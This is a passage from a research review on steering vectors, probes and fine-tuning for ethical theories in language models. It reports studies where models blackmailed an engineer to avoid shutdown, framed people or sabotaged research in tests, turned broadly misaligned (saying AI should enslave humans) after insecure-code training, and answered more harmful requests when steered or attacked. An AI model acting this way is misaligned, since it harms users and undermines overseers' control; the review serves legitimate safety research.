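The main test, on 32 situations, used pushes of only a sixth to a half of the natural size, while the tone vectors passed in all three models only at twice the natural size. At that strength, the results for the theories in Llama and Qwen are too uncertain to place above or below 1/12. OLMo's result of 0.14 is above 1/12, but its answers lost too much coherence or accuracy to meet the researchers' quality limits. Both of OLMo's vectors also lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more. So the experiment shows that the vectors are interchangeable when the push is weak and begin to differ when it is strong, but not in a way that would help someone who wanted a utilitarian answer.

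*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* links the substitution between moral systems to an overlap inside the models. In the 13 models it studied, which have 7 to 72 billion weights, the moral signal that affects judgements lies in a small shared region of the activation space. The study calls this region an endorsement subspace because it concerns approval and disapproval. Steering changed how much the models endorsed things about as often as it changed which framework they emphasised, and the steered answers still mixed frameworks.

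This shared part may not be the same as $s$. According to Xu and Sun, the directions in that study came from contrasts between frameworks, in which a general request for a framework should cancel out. If the directions still substitute for one another, removing the request won't be enough to separate the theories. The subspace already exists after pretraining alone. Supervised fine-tuning reshapes it but preference training does not, which suggests that the choice of fine-tuning examples influences how well a model separates theories more than preference training does.

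The shared mechanism may extend beyond ethics. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, had 14 models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". To find the attention heads that determined whether a model preferred a word like "justified" or one like "wrong", they copied each head's output from one version of a phrase into another and measured how much the model's preference changed. Then they tried phrases about prudence, etiquette (such as whether it is rude to interrupt a speaker), artistic quality and evidence. The same heads had about as large a share of the effect on these other judgements, with a ratio between moral and other judgements of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

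When Liga and colleagues asked what kind of standard a phrase involved, every model still gave the highest probability to the right one at least 81% of the time. But removing the direction that carried this information weakened the preference for the morally better option by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. The study compares moral with other standards, so it can't show that Kantian and utilitarian verdicts use the same heads. But it is another case in which a model distinguishes two kinds of judgement and produces both in much the same way.

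### Why probes find more separation

Probes make the theories look easier to separate. The most interesting result from Xu and colleagues concerns disagreement between a deontology probe and a utilitarianism probe. If the probes give probabilities $p_d$ and $p_u$, and their confidence is $c = 2\lvert p - 0.5\rvert$, the conflict score is

$$C = \lvert p_d - p_u\rvert \times \min(c_d, c_u).$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 and a conflict score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In three models, higher conflict scores correlated with more varied choices over ten answers to the same question (correlations of 0.29 to 0.36).

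That is weak evidence that models use separate signals for the two theories, because the probes partly depended on how the questions were worded, and a difficult question could cause both the disagreement and the varying choices. The probes also stayed confident when they were wrong about other kinds of moral question, so their confidence doesn't show when they are relying on the benchmark's phrasing. Surface wording may also matter inside models. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were most active on variants of the trolley problem. Some of those neurons had descriptions that matched the switching mechanism in the prompt rather than the ethics, but the researchers didn't test whether the neurons affected the answers.

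Separate probe directions also don't guarantee separate steering vectors. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) built both for four values that come up in discussions of climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. The directions of probes trained to detect which questions involved each value had cosines below 0.20 with one another. Steering vectors built by prompting the model to emphasise each value had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. The probe directions were almost perpendicular to the steering vectors, so the directions that detected a value differed from those that made the model express it.

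Xu and Sun's classifier produced nearly the same direction as the average difference, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. It learned to distinguish a framework instruction from a neutral one, whereas the climate probes learned to distinguish questions by topic. The two results only seem to conflict, because the contrast in the training data mattered more than the method used to find the direction. This is also a reason not to treat the overlap that Reblitz-Richardson found among probes for six moral concerns as an estimate of the overlap among steering vectors.

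### Removing the shared part

If $s$ causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to steer along $d$ alone, which Xu and Sun tried. At its natural size, the direction between the two theories produced about a tenth of the separation that instructions did, no more than a random vector of the same length as the original framework vectors. Larger pushes raised this to between a quarter and four tenths while the answers stayed coherent and accurate enough. At eight times the natural size, the figure was just under half in Llama and Qwen, but the answers were no longer good enough, and OLMo's answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

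Pan and colleagues have a more general remedy for spillover, where steering towards one value also changes others. Let $D$ be a matrix whose columns are the steering vectors, each of length 1, and let $w$ list how strongly the user wants each value. Ordinary steering adds $Dw$ to the activations. The overlaps between the vectors form the Gram matrix $G = D^\top D$, whose entries here are just the cosines. The correction is to add

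$$\Delta h = D\,G^{-1} w.$$

The edit then has a projection of exactly $w_j$ along each vector $j$, because $D^\top D G^{-1} w = w$. A value the user hasn't asked for gets a projection of zero.

Here is what the correction would do with a Kantian and a utilitarian vector whose cosine is 0.875. The user wants only Kant, so $w = (1, 0)$. Ordinary steering adds $v_K$, which also has a projection of 0.875 along $v_U$. The correction gives

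$$G^{-1}w = \frac{1}{1 - 0.875^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.875 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.27 \\ -3.73 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the edit becomes $4.27\,v_K - 3.73\,v_U$. Its projection along $v_K$ is 4.27 − 3.73 × 0.875, or 1, and its projection along $v_U$ is 0.

In the climate study, the correction helped. Judge models compared steered and unsteered answers from Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions. Without the correction, the steered answer put more emphasis on the target value 55.2% of the time and on the other values 49.4% of the time. With it, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The net effect, which is the first figure minus the second, rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points, mostly because the steered answers emphasized the other values less. That would be useful against leakage, but 56.8% is still close to the 50% expected without steering.

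Nobody has reported using this correction on ethical theories, but Xu and Sun's results give an idea of what to expect. The corrected edit in the example equals $0.53s + 8d$, and 94% of its squared length lies along $d$. Since the difference between the two vectors is $2d$, this amounts to pushing along the direction between the theories at four times its natural size. At that size, steering in their experiment produced 0.19 to 0.43 times as much separation as instructions did. The correction solves the geometric problem exactly, but much of the gap between steering and prompting would probably remain.

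Another experiment suggests why. Xu and Sun tested whether an averaged vector was too crude for individual cases by taking the activations that the Kantian or utilitarian instruction produced for each specific situation and adding the difference at layer 20. This did no better than the averaged vector. They then replaced the activations of the prompt's last token at every layer with those from the instructed model. The next-token probabilities now matched the instructed model's exactly, but the answers that followed showed at most a tenth of the separation, and the Kantian and utilitarian versions were often identical.

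A model given a Kantian instruction can attend to the instruction's tokens each time it generates a new one. Copying the state of the last prompt token into a run with a neutral prompt makes at most the first word Kantian, and after that the model has only the neutral prompt to attend to. To work as well as an instruction, an intervention would have to keep supplying what the instruction's tokens supply.

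### What the test leaves open

Xu and Sun tested only steering edits that add a fixed vector or replace the state of one token. They didn't test convergent-divergent routing, which blocks one theory's units and works at many layers. Yuan and colleagues also chose their directions so that variation common to both theories would cancel. Xu and Sun's direction between the theories is similar, but it comes from two instructions instead of two blocked runs, so its weak results don't settle how well Yuan and colleagues' method works. Researchers could run the competing-target test on routing without changing anything else, since blocking the utilitarian branch and blocking the deontological branch already form a matched pair.

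Trained edits haven't been tested for this either. Fine-tuning can separate the theories to some extent, as Del Pinal and colleagues showed with matched constitutions, and a small trained adapter might do the same without the shared request for a framework. Shi's framing direction also needs to be compared with a rival direction, although it shouldn't contain that general request because it comes from a contrast between rule questions and outcome questions.

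The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. Larger ones may represent the theories more distinctly, but there is little evidence of this so far. The endorsement subspace appeared in models of up to 72 billion weights. In two models of about 70 billion, Huang and colleagues estimated from their probes that steering could reduce switching between theories by at most 6.7% to 8.9%. That estimate is for consistency in general, so a vector for one theory might do better or worse.

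The scoring is a more serious worry. Xu and Sun had a second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, score 720 of the answers from each model. Its utilitarian scores correlated moderately with the first evaluator's (0.43 to 0.68), but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 and were 0.26 to 0.39 points lower on average. The teacher example may explain some of this disagreement. The first evaluator gave the unsteered answer 0.83 for Kantian reasoning, although the answer contains no test of a maxim and no statement that falsifying evidence would use the student as a means. A stricter evaluator could reasonably have scored it much lower.

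An evaluator with such a loose idea of Kantian reasoning might recognise an answer that states the universal-law test but miss a modest improvement in a steered one, which would make the vectors look more alike than they are. Claude's scores lead to the same conclusion about every vector it assessed. That reduces this worry, but both graders could miss the same improvement. The word-for-word matches don't depend on a grader, but in Llama and OLMo they cover fewer than one pair in ten. The best evidence that doesn't rely on scores is the 85% to 90% geometric overlap between the two vectors.

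The scoring problem also affects the possible remedy, steering along the direction between the theories. Under Claude's scoring, some of the gains for Llama and OLMo are zero or negative. The recovery of up to four tenths is therefore much less certain than the finding that ordinary vectors are alike. Philosophers could settle both points by grading a sample of the steered answers without knowing which vector produced them.

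### Imitating an instruction token by token

Instructions also change a model's activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measure this effect in *Steer Like the LLM*. They have a model write an answer under an instruction, then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. They subtract one set of activations from the other to find the instruction's effect at each token. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the effect was large at some tokens and very small at others. An ordinary steering vector changes the activations at every token by the same amount, so the change is too large at some tokens and too small at others.

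Their replacement decides how hard to push from the activations themselves. For activations $h_i$ at token $i$, the edit is

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h_i + b),$$

where $z$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ the overall strength. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ to bring the edited activations as close as possible to those under the instruction. When $w \cdot h_i + b$ is negative, the token gets no push. In a Kantian answer, the edit might act strongly where the model is about to give a reason or a verdict and leave the description of the case alone.

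The table compares this method with prompting and with two kinds of constant vector. The trait scores cover evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method set to produce answers as coherent as the prompted ones. The *AxBench* scores run from 0 to 2.

| Test | Ordinary vector, one layer | Trained constant vectors, all layers | Token-specific edits, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
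| Traits, Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Traits, Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |
| *AxBench*, Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| *AxBench*, Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

Token-specific edits beat the prompt in every row, while ordinary vectors come nowhere near doing so. But much of the improvement comes from training the vectors to imitate the prompt and applying them at every layer, since constant vectors trained and applied this way do nearly as well. Varying the edit from token to token matters more when only one layer is edited. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the single-layer trait score from 50.1 to 74.7 with the same kind of training.

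The method did less well on formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections. It beat the prompt in only one of four models when edits were made at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer can't capture everything some instructions do. Applying Kant's theory looks more like following such an instruction than like having a trait, because the model has to state the maxim, test it, and hold to the verdict at different points in the answer.

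None of their benchmarks involves ethical theories, and a Kantian version could still learn the request that Kantian and utilitarian instructions share without learning anything specific to Kant. It would be trained to match the activations under a Kantian instruction. If the shared request made up 94% of the squared difference from the uninstructed model, as in the example above, an edit that reproduced only that request, but did so perfectly, would remove 94% of the squared error. It would score well in training and could still produce welfare arguments. Trainers could give more weight to the differences between the Kantian and utilitarian instructions, then put the two resulting edits through the competing-target test.

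Xu and Sun suggest another option, prefix tuning, which trains a short series of vectors placed where an instruction's tokens would be, so the model can attend to them throughout the answer. Both methods can work alongside a written instruction. In one of Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of formatting instructions with a prompt alone and 93.1% when they added a token-specific edit at one layer. The equivalent experiment for ethical theories would start with answers that still contain welfare arguments despite a full Kantian definition in the prompt, and measure whether a Kantian edit removes those arguments more often than a utilitarian edit of the same kind.

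## What fine-tuning does to the model's own values

Fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses for everything, whereas an instruction lasts for one conversation and a developer can switch off a steering vector. Training a model to reason as a Kantian can therefore harm its own values in two ways. The model may start to give Kantian answers when nobody has asked for them. For example, someone who wants ordinary advice about a dying relative may be told whether their choice passes the universal-law test. The model's safety behaviour may also weaken, perhaps because it was trained to follow a theory to conclusions it would normally avoid.

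Whether the first effect is harmful depends on the aim. An and Du changed their model's default on purpose, but the same change is a problem for a user who wants to switch between theories.

### Comparing the model before and after

To detect either harm, researchers can give the same prompts to the original model and the trained one. The first set of prompts should be neutral moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend that her business plan is bad. Let $Y_K(q)$ be the average Kantian score of a model's answers to prompts of type $q$. Training then has a wanted effect and an unwanted one:

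$$\text{gain} = Y_K^{\text{after}}(\text{Kant}) - Y_K^{\text{before}}(\text{Kant}), \qquad \text{spread} = Y_K^{\text{after}}(\text{none}) - Y_K^{\text{before}}(\text{none}).$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that fine-tuning raises a model's score for Kantian reasoning from 55 to 80 when the prompt asks for Kant. If the score rises only from 30 to 33 when the prompt names no theory, the model has learned to reason in Kantian terms on request. A rise from 30 to 70 would mean that it now does so by default.

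The second set tests answers under other moral theories, because a model that now defaults to Kantian reasoning may also use it in answers that should be utilitarian. The third covers safety, and the fourth contains agent tasks in which the model uses tools such as email and could do something wrong. A third model should take the same tests as a control, after the same amount of training on the same dilemmas but with the original model's usual answers, because any further training changes a model a little.

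Researchers also need to count refusals. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared GPT-4o with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on "rational" preferences and one on "moral" ones, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. In early trials, the models often refused to engage. If a fine-tuned model refuses less often than the original, its safety behaviour has changed, and a researcher who discards refusals will miss that change.

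### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. It did this 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

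Betley and colleagues' control experiments are the most relevant to training on moral theories. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching, the same code produced no similar misalignment. They suggest that the model picks up the intent an answer implies. Hiding a flaw in someone's program implies malice, while supplying a flawed program on request implies only helpfulness. If so, an answer that recommends killing a wounded soldier should be less dangerous as training data when the user has asked for a utilitarian analysis.

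Another control, a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests, didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. They would have passed a safety test that counts only refusals. The safety prompts therefore also have to include harmless open questions, which a misaligned model might answer with something alarming.

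The format of the test questions also affects how much misalignment appears. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, misalignment was strongest on questions structured like the training prompts. Asking for answers as Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers in the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. If a Kantian model was trained on dilemmas with options A and B, some of the neutral questions should use the same format.

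Stopping training early doesn't appear to prevent misalignment. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, misaligned choices kept becoming more likely after about 40 training steps, while the model was still improving at its coding task. Pretrained models that had never been trained as assistants also became misaligned, so assistant training isn't the cause.

Training data don't have to be harmful, as insecure code is, to cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some emergent misalignment after training models to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none after training on popular tastes. Training on harmless Kantian analyses might therefore also cause emergent misalignment if their verdicts sound strange coming from an assistant, and ethical theories produce many such verdicts.

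The verdicts in the training data probably matter a great deal. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on each theory's reasons for refusing harmful requests, and the models became safer, at least as measured by refusals. Nobody seems to have run the opposite experiment, training models on answers in which the theory requires something a safe assistant would avoid recommending.

### When a model acquires its stances

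Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances throughout assistant training. They asked four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion weights 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at regular points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. They measured a stance's drift as the change in its average probability between the start and end of a training stage.

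Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances early, and often by a lot. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its neutrality about immigration rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, its neutrality hardly changed (0.01) and its support rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was built to teach political views, but about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Kantian analyses have a much more consistent slant than either dataset, so training on them would probably change a model's default quickly unless something in the prompt marks them as requested.

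Standard preference training afterwards did much less. Most of the changes were small, but Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which is too strong for some of their results. On climate change, the algorithms SimPO and PPO raised support by 0.27 and 0.20, both more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The researchers attribute the small changes to ordinary preference data, where preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style and length and so carry little information about values.

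To check this, they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, DPO, a widely used algorithm, raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers agreed with the model's earlier training. When the preferred answers conflicted with that training, the model moved only part of the way toward them. PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, still changed almost nothing.

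Preference training against leakage needs pairs of this kind. Each pair would rank a faithful Kantian answer above one that compares harms, so the two answers would differ in values by design. The reassuring result about ordinary preference data therefore doesn't apply. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on one-sided preference pairs, which also gave it a firm default. A finished assistant might resist such changes more than the freshly pretrained models did, but its safety behaviour may be no better protected. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that supervised training sets safety behaviour in much the same way.

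### Teaching the reasons

Value training can stay narrow even when developers want it to generalise. Anthropic had found that Claude models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. Their main score is the average rate of misaligned actions across three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

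| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same situations, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

Training on examples of the right action helped little, although each example showed an assistant resisting a temptation similar to those in the tests. Adding the reasons for the action produced most of the improvement. The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though Claude had no tools in those conversations and it was the user who faced the dilemma. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour, whereas the models trained on near-copies of the tests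 improved mainly on the tests. The last row shows how much the results depended on the quality of the answers used for training. In the rewrite, Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and revised the answer to fit.

Training a model to give Kantian advice could also change how the model itself acts. Three million tokens of carefully reasoned advice about users' dilemmas, revised against a written standard, changed what a model did with email and other tools, and good Kantian training data would look like that advice. The case for training on a theory's reasoning is that models learn more from reasons than from verdicts, which would also help the theory spread into the model's own conduct.

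The analogy is imperfect because Anthropic's data presented the constitution's values as Claude's own. A Kantian answer written on request presents someone else's theory, and the model may learn it that way. What a model learns from fine-tuning can depend on what it learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification. A developer might therefore train a model first on documents about an assistant that can apply any moral theory without adopting it, but it is a guess that this would work.

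Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. Together these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers tested persistence only with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which encourages similar behaviour, so the result may not show how well safety behaviour survives training on a theory that sometimes conflicts with it.

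They also noticed that Claude's good behaviour depended partly on its name. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Even after the constitution training, a model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Both results matter for the before-and-after test, because asking a model to answer as a Kantian philosopher also gives it another identity. Some of the safety questions and agent tasks should include such a request.

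In December 2026, seven months after that study, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which also found that the most obvious training data fixed little beyond the tests it resembled. A narrow effect would even suit a user who wants Kantian reasoning only on request. But a developer can't count on the effect staying narrow, given how widely training on a few thousand pieces of bad code changed behaviour. The only way to know whether a change is narrow or broad is to test the model.

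### Moral training under hostile personas

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) comes closest to testing how an ethical theory affects safety. Singh trained Gemma-2-27B with reinforcement learning on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. One version of the model earned an extra reward for acting morally in the game. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's moral reasoning, partly for its consistency with deontology. A control version received random rewards.

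Singh then tested the models on 205 scenarios. Each offered four possible actions, rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. He repeated the scenarios with system prompts that gave the model one of five hostile personas. A quarter of the training episodes had included a persona, but none used the named fictional character in the last column.

| Reward in training | Score with no persona | Average rise with a persona | Score as a named character |
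|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

Lower scores are better, so moral training made the model much harder to corrupt. The model trained with random rewards was exposed to the same personas and didn't improve, so exposure alone can't explain the result. The named character still had a large effect. In a smaller test of 30 scenarios, Gemma-2-9B resisted the other personas after moral training, but the named character affected it as much as before.

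The training also lowered accuracy on 200 questions from the ETHICS benchmark, half about duties and half about common sense, from 78% to about 67%. Those questions don't mention a moral theory, so the drop is the kind of spread that the first part of the before-and-after test is meant to detect. The drop doesn't show that the model's judgement got worse, since a stricter deontologist would reject some of the benchmark's labels. The two smaller models in the study had no such drop.

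One of the hostile personas put outcomes above principles. With the reasoning reward, the model's score under that persona fell from 0.250 to 0.051. The drop is good for safety, but a user who wants a utilitarian analysis also asks the model to put outcomes first, and a model trained to resist the persona might resist that user too. Singh didn't test ordinary requests for other theories, so his results can't show whether the added robustness reduced in-context steerability.

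The cause of the improvement is uncertain too. Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, and only 10 of 3,040 sampled replies qualified for the reward for moral actions. The training curves looked flat, yet the model's behaviour elsewhere changed a great deal, so a developer couldn't have predicted the change from the model's progress on the game. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still push training in a consistent direction, but he didn't run a control with an equally rare reward unrelated to morality.

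### Naming the theory during training

The simplest protection is to name the theory in every training prompt. It gives the model a reason for the answer other than a change in its own values, as the request for insecure code did. It also reduces how much the training has to change. If $p$ is the model's probability for the next token of the training answer and $z$ is that token's logit, the slope of the training loss is

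$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

Suppose the training answer calls the lie to the murderer "wrong", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.1 when the prompt names no theory and 0.7 when it asks for Kant. The push towards "wrong" is then 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. In the second case, the model also does all its learning with the request in the prompt.

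Tan and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for the trait the model should not acquire, then removes the prompt before the model is used. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Once the prompt was removed, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, a training prompt describing the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code, ways to cheat a grader, and the odd tastes, though the models still learned each narrow task.

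Their experiment with two languages is the closest to naming a moral theory in the training prompt. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and without any inoculation the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half carried a prompt about speaking Spanish, the model later answered in French. If the same holds for moral advice, and half the training answers are Kantian while the other half are the model's usual advice, then adding a prompt that names Kantianism to only the Kantian half should keep the usual advice as the default.

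The label has to describe the behaviour. A prompt with similar wording that didn't mention the flaw in the code gave no protection, so an arbitrary tag such as "mode 3" probably wouldn't work as a label for Kant's theory. In another experiment, a prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact, so a theory the model knows poorly, such as Gauthier's, probably needs a full definition.

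The protection is also incomplete. An inoculated model could still show broad misalignment when told that it writes insecure code, even though that prompt was not used in training. A model trained on labelled Kantian answers might similarly give Kantian answers when a question merely mentions duty or respect, so some neutral questions should contain those words. Inoculation can also weaken traits the model is meant to learn. In GPT-4.1, the Spanish prompt made the model learn capitalization less well, and Kant's method is harder to separate from his conclusions than Spanish is from capital letters.

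These tests covered languages, code and tastes rather than values. The closest evidence on values comes from recognition tuning, in which every training example stated a principle and most of the model's cultural defaults stayed in place. No one appears to have measured whether naming an ethical theory in training keeps that theory out of answers when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

### Adding neutral questions

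Labels work better if the training data also includes examples without them. The developer collects the original model's answers to neutral moral questions and mixes them into the training data. If the model starts giving more Kantian answers to those questions, the original answers become less probable, which raises the loss on them, and training pushes the model back towards them.

Tan and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned on 6,000 requests containing a trigger, answered with insecure code, and 6,000 without the trigger, answered with secure code. The model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and normal ones otherwise. This is encouraging for training a model to apply a moral theory only when the prompt names it. It is also a reason to repeat every safety question with the theory named, because a model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present looks safe in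 tests without it.

The added questions must be about morality. In Del Pinal and colleagues' study, half of the training examples were ordinary helpful answers, but these didn't stop consequentialist training from turning the model against deontology. Nie and colleagues included the model's original ratings for the values they weren't trying to change in the training data, and those ratings moved little. Neither study varied the mixture, so the number of neutral questions a Kantian model would need is unknown.

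### Watching and steering during training

A developer can also look for the change inside the model. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as malice or sycophancy. To monitor training, researchers compare the average activations on neutral questions before and after it, and measure the change along the trait's direction $\hat v$:

$$\text{shift} = (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot \hat v.$$

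A large shift is a warning that the model may have acquired the trait, even if few of its answers show it yet.

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. It uses the same logic as inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the prompt. Suppose that fitting the training answers requires a projection of 3 along $\hat v$ and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training makes up the difference of 2 by changing the weights. If the developer adds $2\hat v$ during training, the weights don't have to change to raise the projection, and the projection returns to about 1 once the developer removes the vector.

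Finding the right vector for an ethical theory is difficult. Xu and Sun found that a Kantian vector is mostly the same as a utilitarian one, so a shift along it might mean only that the model has become more inclined to analyse a question from an assigned point of view. Adding the vector during training could stop the model from learning that skill, which the developer wants it to have. The direction between the two theories would be better for both monitoring and preventative steering, but it steers weakly and may not capture what fine-tuning changes. Neither method seems to have been tested with a moral theory.

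### Keeping the changes in an adapter

A removable adapter offers the only exact guarantee. In LoRA, the adapter consists of two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each frozen weight matrix $W$, and the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Removing the adapter $BA$ restores the model's exact original weights, and with them its own values, however badly the training went, unless someone has permanently merged the adapter into the weights.

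An adapter doesn't protect the model's own values while it is loaded. Singh's moral training used LoRA, and the drop of about 11 points on ETHICS occurred with the adapter in place. He didn't report results without it, but removing the adapter restores the original weights, so the drop must disappear. The problem is then deciding when to load the adapter. A conversation can begin with a request for Kant's view of a lie to a dying patient and go on to "So what should I tell her?", which may be a request for the model's own advice. The software would then have to unload the adapter, or at least ask which answer the user wants.

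## What steering does to the model's own values

Like a removable adapter, a steering vector has the advantage of leaving the original weights unchanged. Once the developer stops adding it, the next conversation starts with exactly the original model. Steering during training, as in preventative steering, is an exception because training changes the weights.

This guarantee applies only after the vector is turned off. While the vector is on, it usually changes the activations at every token, including the tokens of a request that the model should refuse. A model also represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Pushing the activations along one direction therefore also moves them along others.

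For safety, the refusal direction is the most important of these. Researchers find it by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction makes the model refuse. A steering vector that points partly the opposite way will weaken refusals, whatever trait it is meant to control.

### Harmful requests during steering

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, none chosen for a connection with refusal. They then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, with and without simple attacks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

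In the most striking example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 4% of the harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. When steering was combined with an attack, it answered 80%. Across all traits and steering strengths, steering raised the share of harmful requests a model answered by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50.

The 42% is an extreme case. Without attacks, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 points, and the change averaged 3.3 points for that Qwen model. Two of the researchers later tested a self-awareness vector in the same model with a different judge, and the rate rose by only 8 points at the highest strength. Attacks made the effects much larger, so a steered model could look safe in an ordinary test and still be much easier to attack.

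The meanings of the traits didn't predict these changes. Steering towards sycophancy made models answer more harmful requests, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them answer fewer. The vectors' overlap with the refusal direction predicted the changes much better. In five of the six models, it explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors under one of the attacks, but it explained almost none in the smallest model. One of the vectors that strengthened refusal also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

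*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on a model's own values, because it describes a direction that controls which options the model prefers. Steering along this direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering the opposite way lowered compliance with benign requests from 100% to 70%.

The same direction affected whether the model noticed ethical problems. In one test, an executive wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Applying the steering to that part of the prompt stopped the model from raising the problem. On matched prompts with no ethical problem, steering the opposite way made the model report one 49% of the time. Counting only refusals would not have detected either change.

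### Forecasting side effects

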